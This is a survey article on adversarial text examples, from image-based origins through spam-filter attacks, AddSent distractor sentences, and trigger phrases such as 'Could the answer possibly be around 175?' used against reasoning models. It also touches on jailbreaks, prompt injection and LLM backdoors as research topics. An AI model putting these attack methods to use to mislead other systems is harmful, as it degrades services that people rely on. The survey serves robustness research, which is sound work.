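# Methods for generating adversarial text examples since 2017

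## What an adversarial text example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer, as a person would judge it, has not changed. In an adversarial text example, the input is a piece of writing, such as a film review or a news item, and some of its letters, words or sentences have been changed. The model that gets it wrong is called the victim model, the alteration is called the perturbation, and a procedure for finding such alterations is called an attack. Researchers use attacks to find out how far a model's accuracy on ordinary test data can be trusted, and to produce extra training data that makes the model harder to fool. The idea and the name come from work on images.

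### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and returns a label. For an image x and a wrong label they chose, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier give x + r that label. In one set of 64 images, they got AlexNet, then a leading classifier, to label every altered image an ostrich, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise is far less harmful. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

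The search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Training a network means reducing a loss J, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

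x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Their best-known picture, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after the change. There ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have such a large effect. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, moving every input by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the total by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so an ε of 0.007 shifts the total by about a thousand times the average weight size, though no single pixel changes noticeably. They argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same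 thing to happen.

### Two obstacles in text

The method used on images depends on changing every input slightly, which text does not allow. A neural text classifier first looks up each word in a table of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the model. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to these numbers, just as with pixels. But the table has one entry per word, so a small step along the gradient almost always lands between entries, on a point that corresponds to no word. Rounding to the nearest entry usually brings back the original word. The attacker therefore has to switch to a different word, whose embedding may be far away, and a gradient is a reliable guide only nearby. The attacker also cannot spread many tiny changes across the text, because a 70-word review has only 70 places for a substitution and each substitution replaces a whole word.

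The other obstacle is that readers can see changes to a text. The documentation for TextAttack, a software toolkit for such attacks, points out in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* that two texts cannot be indistinguishable unless they are identical. A visible change may also change the meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of deleting a negation, which can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. If the meaning has changed, the model's new answer may be correct, and the attack has exposed no error.

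Attackers cannot make changes to a text invisible, so they try to keep the new text similar to the original. TextAttack distinguishes visual similarity, where the new text looks like the original with a typo or two, from semantic similarity, where it is a paraphrase. Readers can easily see a misspelling but are rarely misled by it, whereas they may not notice a synonym that changes the meaning.

### The definition

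Let f be the victim model and x a text to which f gives the correct label y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) differs from f(x) and the pair (x, x′) satisfies a set of constraints. A constraint may cap the number of words changed, or the edit distance, which counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. It may also require the embeddings of the old and new words to have high cosine similarity, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition closer to the one for images, in which the size of the perturbation must stay below a threshold and further conditions, such as semantic similarity, must be met.

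All these constraints are proxies for validity, the property that people would still give x′ the label y. No formula guarantees validity, and a text can pass every automatic check but still read differently to a person. Testing whether the constraints preserve validity therefore requires experiments with readers.

The definition so far describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t. In the gradient method, an untargeted attack takes steps that raise the loss on the correct label, while a targeted attack takes steps that lower the loss on t. Targeted attacks are harder when there are many labels. When there are only two, such as positive and negative for a review, the two kinds of attack are the same.

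### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

Attacks differ in how much access to the victim they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the victim's parameters and compute gradients through it. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only send texts to the victim and read the probabilities it returns, for instance 93% positive and 7% negative. In a label-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based, the victim returns only its final answer. "Black-box" is the usual loose term for any attack that is not white-box, so it covers both score-based and label-only attacks. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell whether an edit has helped a little, while one who sees only the label learns of no change until it flips. Each text sent to the victim is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's efficiency.

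A transfer attack needs no queries to the victim model during the search. The attacker builds examples against their own model, then tries them on the victim, hoping the two models share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that models often do. In their experiments, a network with smaller layers misclassified about 20% of the digits altered to fool another network, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise.

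Researchers also commonly sort attacks by the unit of text they change. Character-level attacks misspell words or swap in look-alike symbols, word-level attacks replace, insert or delete whole words, and sentence-level attacks add a sentence or rewrite one. In principle, any of these can be combined with any level of access.

### Measuring success

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. An attack skips the 100 that the model already gets wrong and makes the model misclassify 810 of the other 900. The attack success rate is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all reviews that the model still gets right, which is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. It equals the original accuracy times the share of attacks that fail (0.9 × 0.1). If the model had started with only 700 correct answers, the same 90% success rate would leave its accuracy at 7%, and the attack would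 look stronger even though it had done no better.

A real TextAttack run shows the same arithmetic. The victim model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, changed the prediction on 128 of those 157, for a success rate of 81.5% and an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. The successful attacks changed 15.5% of the words and took 32.7 queries on average. Any report of a success rate should include these last two figures, because an attack with no limit on edits or queries can succeed by replacing the whole text.

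### The usual victims

Most attacks target classifiers, and the same few tasks recur. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a review is favourable. A standard dataset is IMDB, which has 50,000 film reviews averaging nearly 200 words. In topic classification, the model assigns a news item to a subject, commonly using data from AG's News. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, the model is given two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Changing a single word can easily alter the correct answer in this task, so it is especially hard to keep an example valid. In the form of question answering most relevant here, the model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question.

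Early attacks mostly targeted convolutional networks, which detect short local patterns of words, and LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word while keeping a memory of earlier words. Later attacks targeted BERT and related masked language models, which are first trained to predict hidden words from their context and then trained further on the task in question.

### Before 2017

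People altered text to defeat classifiers long before the term "adversarial example" was in use. Spam filters in the early 2000s learned which words were typical of spam, so senders wrote "vi@gra" or padded their messages with ordinary words.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a formal problem. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The attacker knows all the weights and looks for the smallest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database,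 it missed 408. A filter designed to anticipate the attacks missed 93 and 164, but it was given exact knowledge of how the attacker would proceed. The synonym experiment closely resembles later attacks on neural networks, but its filter ignored word order, and the paper reports no test of how the altered messages read.

Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) that an attacker who knows every weight is not very realistic. Their companion paper of the same year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured what an attacker could do with less knowledge, using mail that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Adding words common in ordinary English worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get the median blocked message through. Choosing words that are frequent in normal text and rare in spam reduced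 this to 112 for a naive Bayes filter and 149 for a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression), still without querying the filter.

They then let the attacker send test messages and see only whether the filter blocked them, which is effectively a label-only attack. The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message and turns the first into the second a word at a time until the filter classifies it as spam. This yields two messages that differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the filter's decision boundary. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the message that is barely spam, and any word that gets it past the filter is a "good word". Against naive Bayes, the attacker needed to add 59 words after about 3,100 queries. A more thorough version that ranked the good words needed 29 but took about 62,000 queries. Nine words were enough against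 the maximum-entropy filter, which was the more accurate of the two. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed this line of work a year later.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) extended adversarial text examples to neural networks. The target was an LSTM that classified film reviews, with a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 numbers in each embedding. The attack is white-box and is designed to handle the discreteness of text. It selects a word in the review and computes, for each number in the word's embedding, whether raising or lowering it would make the current label less likely. It then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the current one in the most similar pattern of increases and decreases. It repeats these steps until the label changes. The attack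 succeeded on all of the roughly 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words.

Those were the reviews the model had trained on, and it classified them all correctly before the attack, compared with only 78% of unseen reviews. The 100% result therefore does not show how well the attack would work on new text. The attack can also produce ungrammatical text. It changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work. Wang and colleagues attribute the bad grammar to the attack's random choice of which words to replace. When they tested the same two sentences on ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service, the classification also changed from negative to positive. This is only one example, but the altered sentence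 fooled a system it was not designed to attack.

Surveys disagree about who first generated adversarial text examples. Wang and colleagues credit Papernot and colleagues, whose 2016 paper they consider the earliest to produce such examples for a deep network. Zhang and colleagues credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang, whose 2017 paper misled question-answering models by adding a sentence to the passage, and they date the whole topic from that year. Their survey also describes the 2016 attack at some length, but they stress that Jia and Liang's work quickly drew the attention of language-processing researchers. Elsewhere they make the smaller claim that it was the first attack on reading comprehension. They may have given the 2016 paper less weight because it was presented as a study of recurrent networks in general, with a second experiment on synthetic sequences of numbers.

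Wang and colleagues are right about the dates if the victim model has to be a neural network. If other kinds of model count, the starting point moves back to attacks on spam filters, because a spam message with 20 harmless words added is still spam to any reader and so meets the definition. The case for starting in 2017 is that language-processing researchers took up the problem as their own that year.

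## How fast the literature has grown

There was very little work on adversarial text examples in 2017 and a good deal a few years later. The available counts of this growth are hard to compare because they differ in whether they cover text alone or every kind of data, and in whether they are meant to be complete or selective.

### Text papers up to 2021

By the end of November 2019, Wang and colleagues had collected 47 papers on adversarial texts from security, artificial intelligence, language processing and software engineering. Three dealt with testing and verification and one focused on defence, which leaves 43 on attacks.

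The survey by Zhang and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in June 2020, analyses 40 representative works chosen from those that had appeared since 2017, so its figure is not a count of the whole literature. According to their preprint, they selected papers from seven leading conferences, plus unpublished manuscripts that they judged on quality, novelty and citations. Because the topic was so new, they required only a little over five citations for manuscripts more than a year old and set no minimum for very recent ones.

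*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) still describes the number of publications as small. It discusses three earlier reviews, only one of which is entirely about text, and the survey by Wang and colleagues is not among them. Even people writing surveys apparently could miss much of the literature.

*Must-read Papers on Textual Adversarial Attack and Defense*, a reading list that Qi, Yang and Zang maintained for the language-processing group at Tsinghua University, gives a year-by-year view of the literature. It is usually known by the name of its online repository, TAADpapers. In spring 2021 it held 82 entries, 52 of them attack papers. Those 52 divide as follows by year of publication and by the unit of text that the attack changes.

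| Year | Sentence | Word | Character | Several | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2018 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 2019 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 2020 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2021 (to spring) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The number of entries on the list jumps in 2018 and hardly changes from year to year after that. A list of papers that people must read cannot grow as fast as the literature, so the steady count doesn't show that research had levelled off. The list's composition is more informative. Word-level attacks rose from five of the 16 entries for 2018 to 12 of the 16 for 2020, while purely character-level attacks disappeared.

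TAADpapers also lists more defence papers than Wang and colleagues found. They found one specialised defence paper up to November 2019, but the list has four from conferences held in 2019, and three more from that year on certified robustness, meaning proofs that no change of a given kind can alter a model's answer. Some of these had only just appeared when Wang and colleagues stopped counting. Others may have fallen under a different heading.

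Some growth was to be expected because language processing as a whole was expanding. According to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), the field's main conference, ACL, published 194 papers in 2017, 571 in 2020 and 864 in 2024. EMNLP, another large conference, went from 324 in 2017 to 752 in 2020 and 1,048 in 2023. Between 2017 and 2020, the two conferences grew by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3, while the attack entries on TAADpapers rose from two to 16. Attacks on text therefore outpaced the field at first, but at least on this list, they did not between 2018 and 2020, when the entries stayed at 16 while ACL more than doubled.

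### Papers on every kind of data

The largest count covers adversarial examples in all types of data, including images, sound and text. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, kept a public list of papers about adversarial examples on arXiv, the server where researchers post manuscripts. His beginner's guide (2018), last revised on 26 November 2019, links to the list and gives its size as "1000+". The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. Between those dates it grew by an average of at most about 180 papers a month, since "1000+" is a minimum.

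The 47 text papers of November 2019 amount to less than 5% of Carlini's figure. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison in a graph and wrote that studies of text were still rare, although both counts had risen sharply over three years.

Waseda University had added 2,806 papers to the list by 1 September 2026, covering submissions since 15 September 2025. That is about 240 a month, a third more than the earlier average of 180. There is no sign of acceleration within the year, as July 2026 had 220 papers and August 226, both a little below the mean. The rise from 180 to 240 is not reliable evidence of faster growth, because Waseda's papers enter the list in a different way.

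Lorenz (2024) took the idea of compiling a list from Carlini, includes papers that focus on adversarial examples or use them extensively, and warns that the volume of papers makes omissions likely. SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers by Trustworthy-AI-Group*, a page on a site that summarises software repositories, describes another continuation of Carlini's list, built on its entries up to September 2023.

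### How a classifier chooses the papers

Waseda's list depends on a simple text classifier, trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries. The first stage, TF-IDF, turns a paper into a set of word weights. In its basic form, the weight of a word is

(number of times it occurs in the paper) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of papers in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word such as "perturbation" gets a high weight if the paper uses it often and most other papers do not use it at all. The second stage, logistic regression, multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100%. Any paper that scores at least 40% goes on the list. In the usual set-up this kind of model ignores word order.

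On papers held back from training, the classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998. This means that 99.8% of the time, a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list scores higher than a randomly chosen paper that does not. But AUC measures ranking, so it doesn't show how many wrong papers score above the 40% threshold. Suppose 20,000 papers arrive in a month and 150 of them belong on the list. If all 150 score above 40%, along with 0.4% of the other 19,850, then 79 of the 229 papers added, about a third, do not belong. The test also measures agreement with the old list, so it cannot show how well the classifier handles topics that barely existed when Carlini was collecting papers.

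The August titles show that the list does overcount. Nine of the 226 mention federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The usual concern there is that a participant will corrupt the training. Nineteen mention backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training. Adversarial examples exploit errors that a model makes without such tampering. Three concern intrusion detection, where the input is network traffic. Papers on these topics share much of their vocabulary with work on adversarial examples, so a classifier that uses only words will tend to include them. A few entries have no evident connection with fooling a model, including a study of Spectre (a family of hardware security flaws) and one on dividing defensive resources in a game.

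The total is also sensitive to the threshold. Fifty-five of the August papers score between 40% and 49%, so a threshold of 50% would remove almost a quarter of that month's papers. A threshold of 90% would leave only 40.

### What one month's papers are about

These totals do not show a trend for text, because the list does not separate text from other data. The titles allow a rough separation, and sorting the 226 papers from August 2026 by hand gives four groups.

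| Subject of the title | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs to text classifiers | 8 | 3.5% | *OASIS: Optimizing Attacker Sequences for Hard-Label Black-Box Text Attacks* |
| Chat models and agents | 84 | 37% | *LongPIBench: A Long-Context Benchmark for Prompt Injection* |
| Images, video and robot vision | 53 | 23% | *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* |
| Everything else | 81 | 36% | *REPLICANT: Learning Policies for Evading and Hardening Malware Detectors* |

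The sort covers every title in that month but no abstracts, and it counts defences and benchmarks as well as attacks. The figure for images is almost certainly too low. Many titles in the last group mention a general method, such as a new form of adversarial training, without naming the data, and researchers usually test such methods on images.

Judging by the titles, only OASIS of the eight text papers clearly presents a new attack on text models of the kind that filled the early reading lists. The others deal with classifiers that detect fraudulent text messages, social media bots, disinformation or machine-written text (two papers), and with content moderation systems (two papers). At least one of these, on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, may not involve deliberately altering the input. Four papers from other groups could arguably count as text papers. They concern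 programming-language models, questions put to a knowledge base, backdoors in language-model classifiers, and changes of wording that make a chat model state falsehoods. Adding all four would raise the share of text papers to about 5%.

In the second group, ten titles mention jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Eleven mention prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. Another eleven concern systems that retrieve documents before answering, mostly the danger that someone has planted false documents. One of these also mentions prompt injection.

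The classifier's confidence scores are much lower for papers on chat models and agents than for papers on images. Only five of the 40 papers scoring 90% or more deal with chat models and agents, but 28 of the 55 scoring below 50% do. The 37% figure therefore depends partly on the threshold Waseda chose. A stricter threshold would make the share of image papers much larger, and a looser one would probably make the share of chat model papers larger.

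### Did attacks on text decline after 2023?

A user of the TAADpapers repository posted a question titled "Why are there fewer papers after 2023?" Ecosyste.ms' *thunlp/TAADpapers issues and pull requests*, an index of activity on the repository, lists the question as closed and records three comments but not their text. Judging by the conference papers that others were submitting around the same time, the question dates from about the turn of 2024. That is too early to be evidence of a lasting decline, because papers from 2024 had hardly begun to appear and those from late 2023 may not yet have reached the list.

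Declining upkeep of TAADpapers could also explain its shortage of new entries after 2023, even if research had not slowed. The list relies on volunteers, many of whom wrote papers that appear on it. Qi and colleagues thank Di Jin, Boxin Wang, Thai Le and Rishabh Maheshwary for contributions, and all four have attacks on the list. Judging by the numbered requests in the index, submissions appear to have peaked at about 13 a year around 2020–21, run at about ten a year for the next two years, and fallen to about seven in the year to mid-2024. These figures are approximate because the index gives only relative dates, and a single request may add several papers or just correct a link. According to SourcePulse's *TAADpapers by thunlp*, by April 2026 the list had not changed for ten months, and Yang was the only one of the three original compilers still maintaining it.

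Automatic collection would not solve the problem by itself. Another list of text papers, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, includes *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, presumably because of the word "attackable", but that paper is about which claims in a debate are open to rebuttal.

The field is probably no smaller than it was in its early years. Eight papers a month would make 96 a year, about twice what Wang and colleagues found for the whole period up to November 2019. That comparison overstates the growth, because Waseda includes a wide range of papers and only OASIS is clearly the older kind of attack. But even one such paper a month would make 12 a year, not far below the 14 to 16 attack papers that TAADpapers lists for each year from 2018 to 2020, and August's count may have been unusually low. The field could still have shrunk from a higher peak in 2021 or 2022, as neither source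 covers those years for text alone.

If there was such a fall, or a plateau, chat models may not have caused it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that classify rows of data such as loan applications, finds that publications rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then began to stabilise. ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022. Research topics can mature without a rival topic drawing researchers away, although the review covers only 53 publications on a small subject.

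The other reading, that the work moved to chat models under new names, has better support. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) already predicted an "adversarial arms race" in language processing over ChatGPT and its competitors. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) explains that earlier models had narrow tasks, usually classification, and attackers had a clear aim, which was to make the model misclassify as many inputs as possible. A chat model has no fixed set of labels, so researchers have to define success differently, and the new definitions bring new names. In August 2026, papers on chat models and agents outnumbered those on text classifiers by more than ten to one.

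Some of this work still meets the definition of an adversarial example. If someone appends a string of odd characters to a dangerous request and a chat model complies, the model is wrong because the correct response is still a refusal. Prompt injection can also fit, when the planted text doesn't change the right answer to the user's request. Much of the other work does not fit, because a jailbreak written from scratch has no original text to compare it with, and a benchmark of agent safety may not alter any inputs.

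The work on chat models looks more like a large addition to the work on text classifiers than a replacement for it. Text papers made up less than 5% of the adversarial literature in 2019 and 3.5% of Waseda's list in August 2026, or about 5% on the generous count. The 2019 and 2026 figures come from different methods, but they don't suggest a collapse. The boundary between the two kinds of work is also blurred. One of the August papers on moderation attacks a system that is itself a large language model. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* applies the old idea of changing the wording while keeping the meaning to models that write their answers.

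## Adding a misleading sentence to a passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew language-processing researchers to this subject with an attack that added one sentence to the end of a passage and left the original text unchanged. The added sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same. Question-answering models that had been finding the right answer took a wrong one from the new sentence.

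### The task and its score

The test used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Because a model picking out the answer may select a word too many or too few, the usual score, F1, gives partial credit. If p is the share of the selected words that belong to the correct answer, and r is the share of the correct answer's words that the model selected, then

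F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model selects "quarterback John Elway", then p is 2/3, r is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A model's overall score is its average F1 across all questions, usually written out of 100. The best model in mid-2017 scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so models seemed close to human performance.

### How AddSent builds the sentence

Jia and Liang call their main attack AddSent. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

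The program first alters the question so that the finished sentence is about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. For example, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program leaves the passage unchanged.

The next step is to pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. For a person, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". The real answer in this example is a proper noun that the software could not classify further, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

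About 50 hand-written grammatical rules then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." These statements are often clumsy, so five crowdworkers each correct the wording, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer, leaving up to five sentences. AddSent appends each one to the passage in turn, runs the victim model, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. It uses only the model's answers, so it is a label-only attack, and it needs very few queries.

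In another example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer in the passage is John Elway, and BiDAF, a strong model of the time, answered correctly. After the attack added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

### Variants with less access and with more

AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random. It never queries the victim, and every model gets the same altered passage.

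AddAny drops grammar altogether and searches for any ten words that mislead the model. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that minimises the expected F1:

Σₐ P(a) · F1(a, correct answer)

where P(a) is the probability the model gives to answer a. This makes AddAny a score-based attack. The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions, and after three failed passes it adds four new random starting points. For a ten-word question, that comes to as many as 5,400 queries. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. A further variant, AddCommon, may not use the question's words unless they happen to be common ones.

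Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on 12 more published models. They used 1,000 questions. The scores below are average F1, and the AddOneSent scores are averages of the individual results in the paper.

| Added text | Access to the victim | Four main models | All 16 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
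| AddSent | Answers | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | None | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddCommon | Probabilities | 46.1 | – | – |
| AddAny | Probabilities | 6.7 | – | – |

AddSent's procedure inflates the 13-point drop in people's scores because it keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage. With five groups of readers, one is quite likely to make a mistake even on an easy question. Under AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points while the 16 models lost almost 29. When the four main models went wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had made BiDAF answer wrongly and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question.

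The models seem to have been matching words. They were fooled less often when the passage repeated a phrase from the question exactly, and when the question was short, since changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it. AddSent's sentences also worked well on models they had not been chosen for, but AddAny's word sequences did not. Sequences that cut the score of BiDAF's stronger version to 2.7 left the two Match-LSTM models at about 50.

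### What retraining fixed

The obvious remedy is to train on altered passages. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on the original data plus one added sentence per example, without using crowdworkers because of the cost. BiDAF's score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary passages fell by less than a point.

They then changed the attack by putting the sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and using new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few specific names as answers. Training against one attack may therefore give very little protection against a slightly different one.

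### Distraction and sensitivity

Attacks that misspell a word or swap in a synonym succeed when a small change that should not matter alters the model's output. Jia and Liang call this weakness oversensitivity. Their own attack exploits the opposite weakness, which they call overstability. A model that relies on shared words treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as much the same, even though they are about different people and years.

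Replacing a word with a synonym may damage the meaning of the text, whereas adding a sentence leaves the original text intact. The example is valid as long as the new sentence has no bearing on the answer. This condition was easy to meet with sentences about the wrong television network, but much harder to meet when researchers applied the method to arithmetic.

### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

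Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. The right answer is $48, but OpenAI's Codex answered $96 when it reasoned step by step. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions first, it used the neighbour's ten months in the calculation and got $960.

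"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" (2023) added irrelevant sentences to 100 math problems that Codex could solve with at least one style of prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, Codex's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, and it solved every variant of only 6% of the problems. The 6% figure sounds worse than it is because each problem had about 40 variants. Even a model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would solve every variant of only 13% of the problems.

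As with AddSent, the added sentence was more misleading when it resembled the original text. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) built the best-known version of this test, GSM-NoOp, in *GSM-Symbolic* by adding clauses that seem relevant but should not affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took the results as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

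*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. The original problems were never public, so the post's new test used clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the same style. The full set of 945 clauses reproduced the large drop, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. In one rejected clause, a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, so adjusting the total is not a mistake.

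The objection is a good one, but the filter may be too strict. It rejected a clause about last month's sale price, which most people would ignore, yet passed one about days off taken in an earlier month. A second model applying the same test kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models often disagreed, although the losses were negligible with either. Using one language model to decide which clauses might confuse another, and then removing them, is also somewhat circular. With only 117 problems, a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed. The post shows that ambiguity could account for most of the drop, and collecting readers' answers would be the best way to determine how much.

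### Phrases that fit any problem

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers, which are fixed phrases that an attacker can add to any problem without reading it. Earlier researchers had found triggers with gradients. Rajeev and colleagues instead used one language model, GPT-4o, to propose additions to a problem, and a second to judge whether the attacked model's answer was now wrong. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o revised its addition, up to 20 times.

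The attack targeted DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Querying R1 thousands of times was too slow and expensive, so the search ran on the cheaper DeepSeek V3. Of 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, the search found misleading versions of 574, and 114 of these also seemed to make R1 answer wrongly. The researchers then read those 114 and found that only 60% kept the meaning of the original problem. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of that group, so roughly half of the 114 were real successes.

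The three triggers selected were advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On 225 new problems, R1's error rate was 1.5% without a trigger and 4.5% with triggers, counting a problem as wrong if R1 failed it with any of the three. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0% with triggers, about 2.8 times its rate without them.

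The tripling may overstate the triggers' effect. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single attempt, three attempts without a trigger could produce an error rate of nearly 4.5%, provided the errors fell on different problems. The results for single triggers are more informative. The question about 175 doubled R1's errors and the savings advice multiplied them by 1.7, but the cat remark left them unchanged, contrary to the paper's title and its claim that the remark more than doubles the chance of an error.

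The question about 175 is also less irrelevant than the other two, since it is a hint from the person asking. R1 had correctly answered 61 to one geometry problem. With the hint added, its reasoning reached a contradiction, cited the hint, and ended with 175 as the answer. The response grew from 2,346 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16,420. Longer responses were more common than wrong answers. 16.2% of R1's responses and 9.9% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice their original length, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

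### Reasoning models in 2026

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) reported the largest drops in score of that year in *Lost in the Noise*. They added three kinds of distracting material to 11 tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use: random documents, random chat logs, and "hard negatives", which are misleading passages that a language model wrote for each question. With hard negatives, average scores fell by 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for DeepSeek R1 and 81% for a small model derived from R1.

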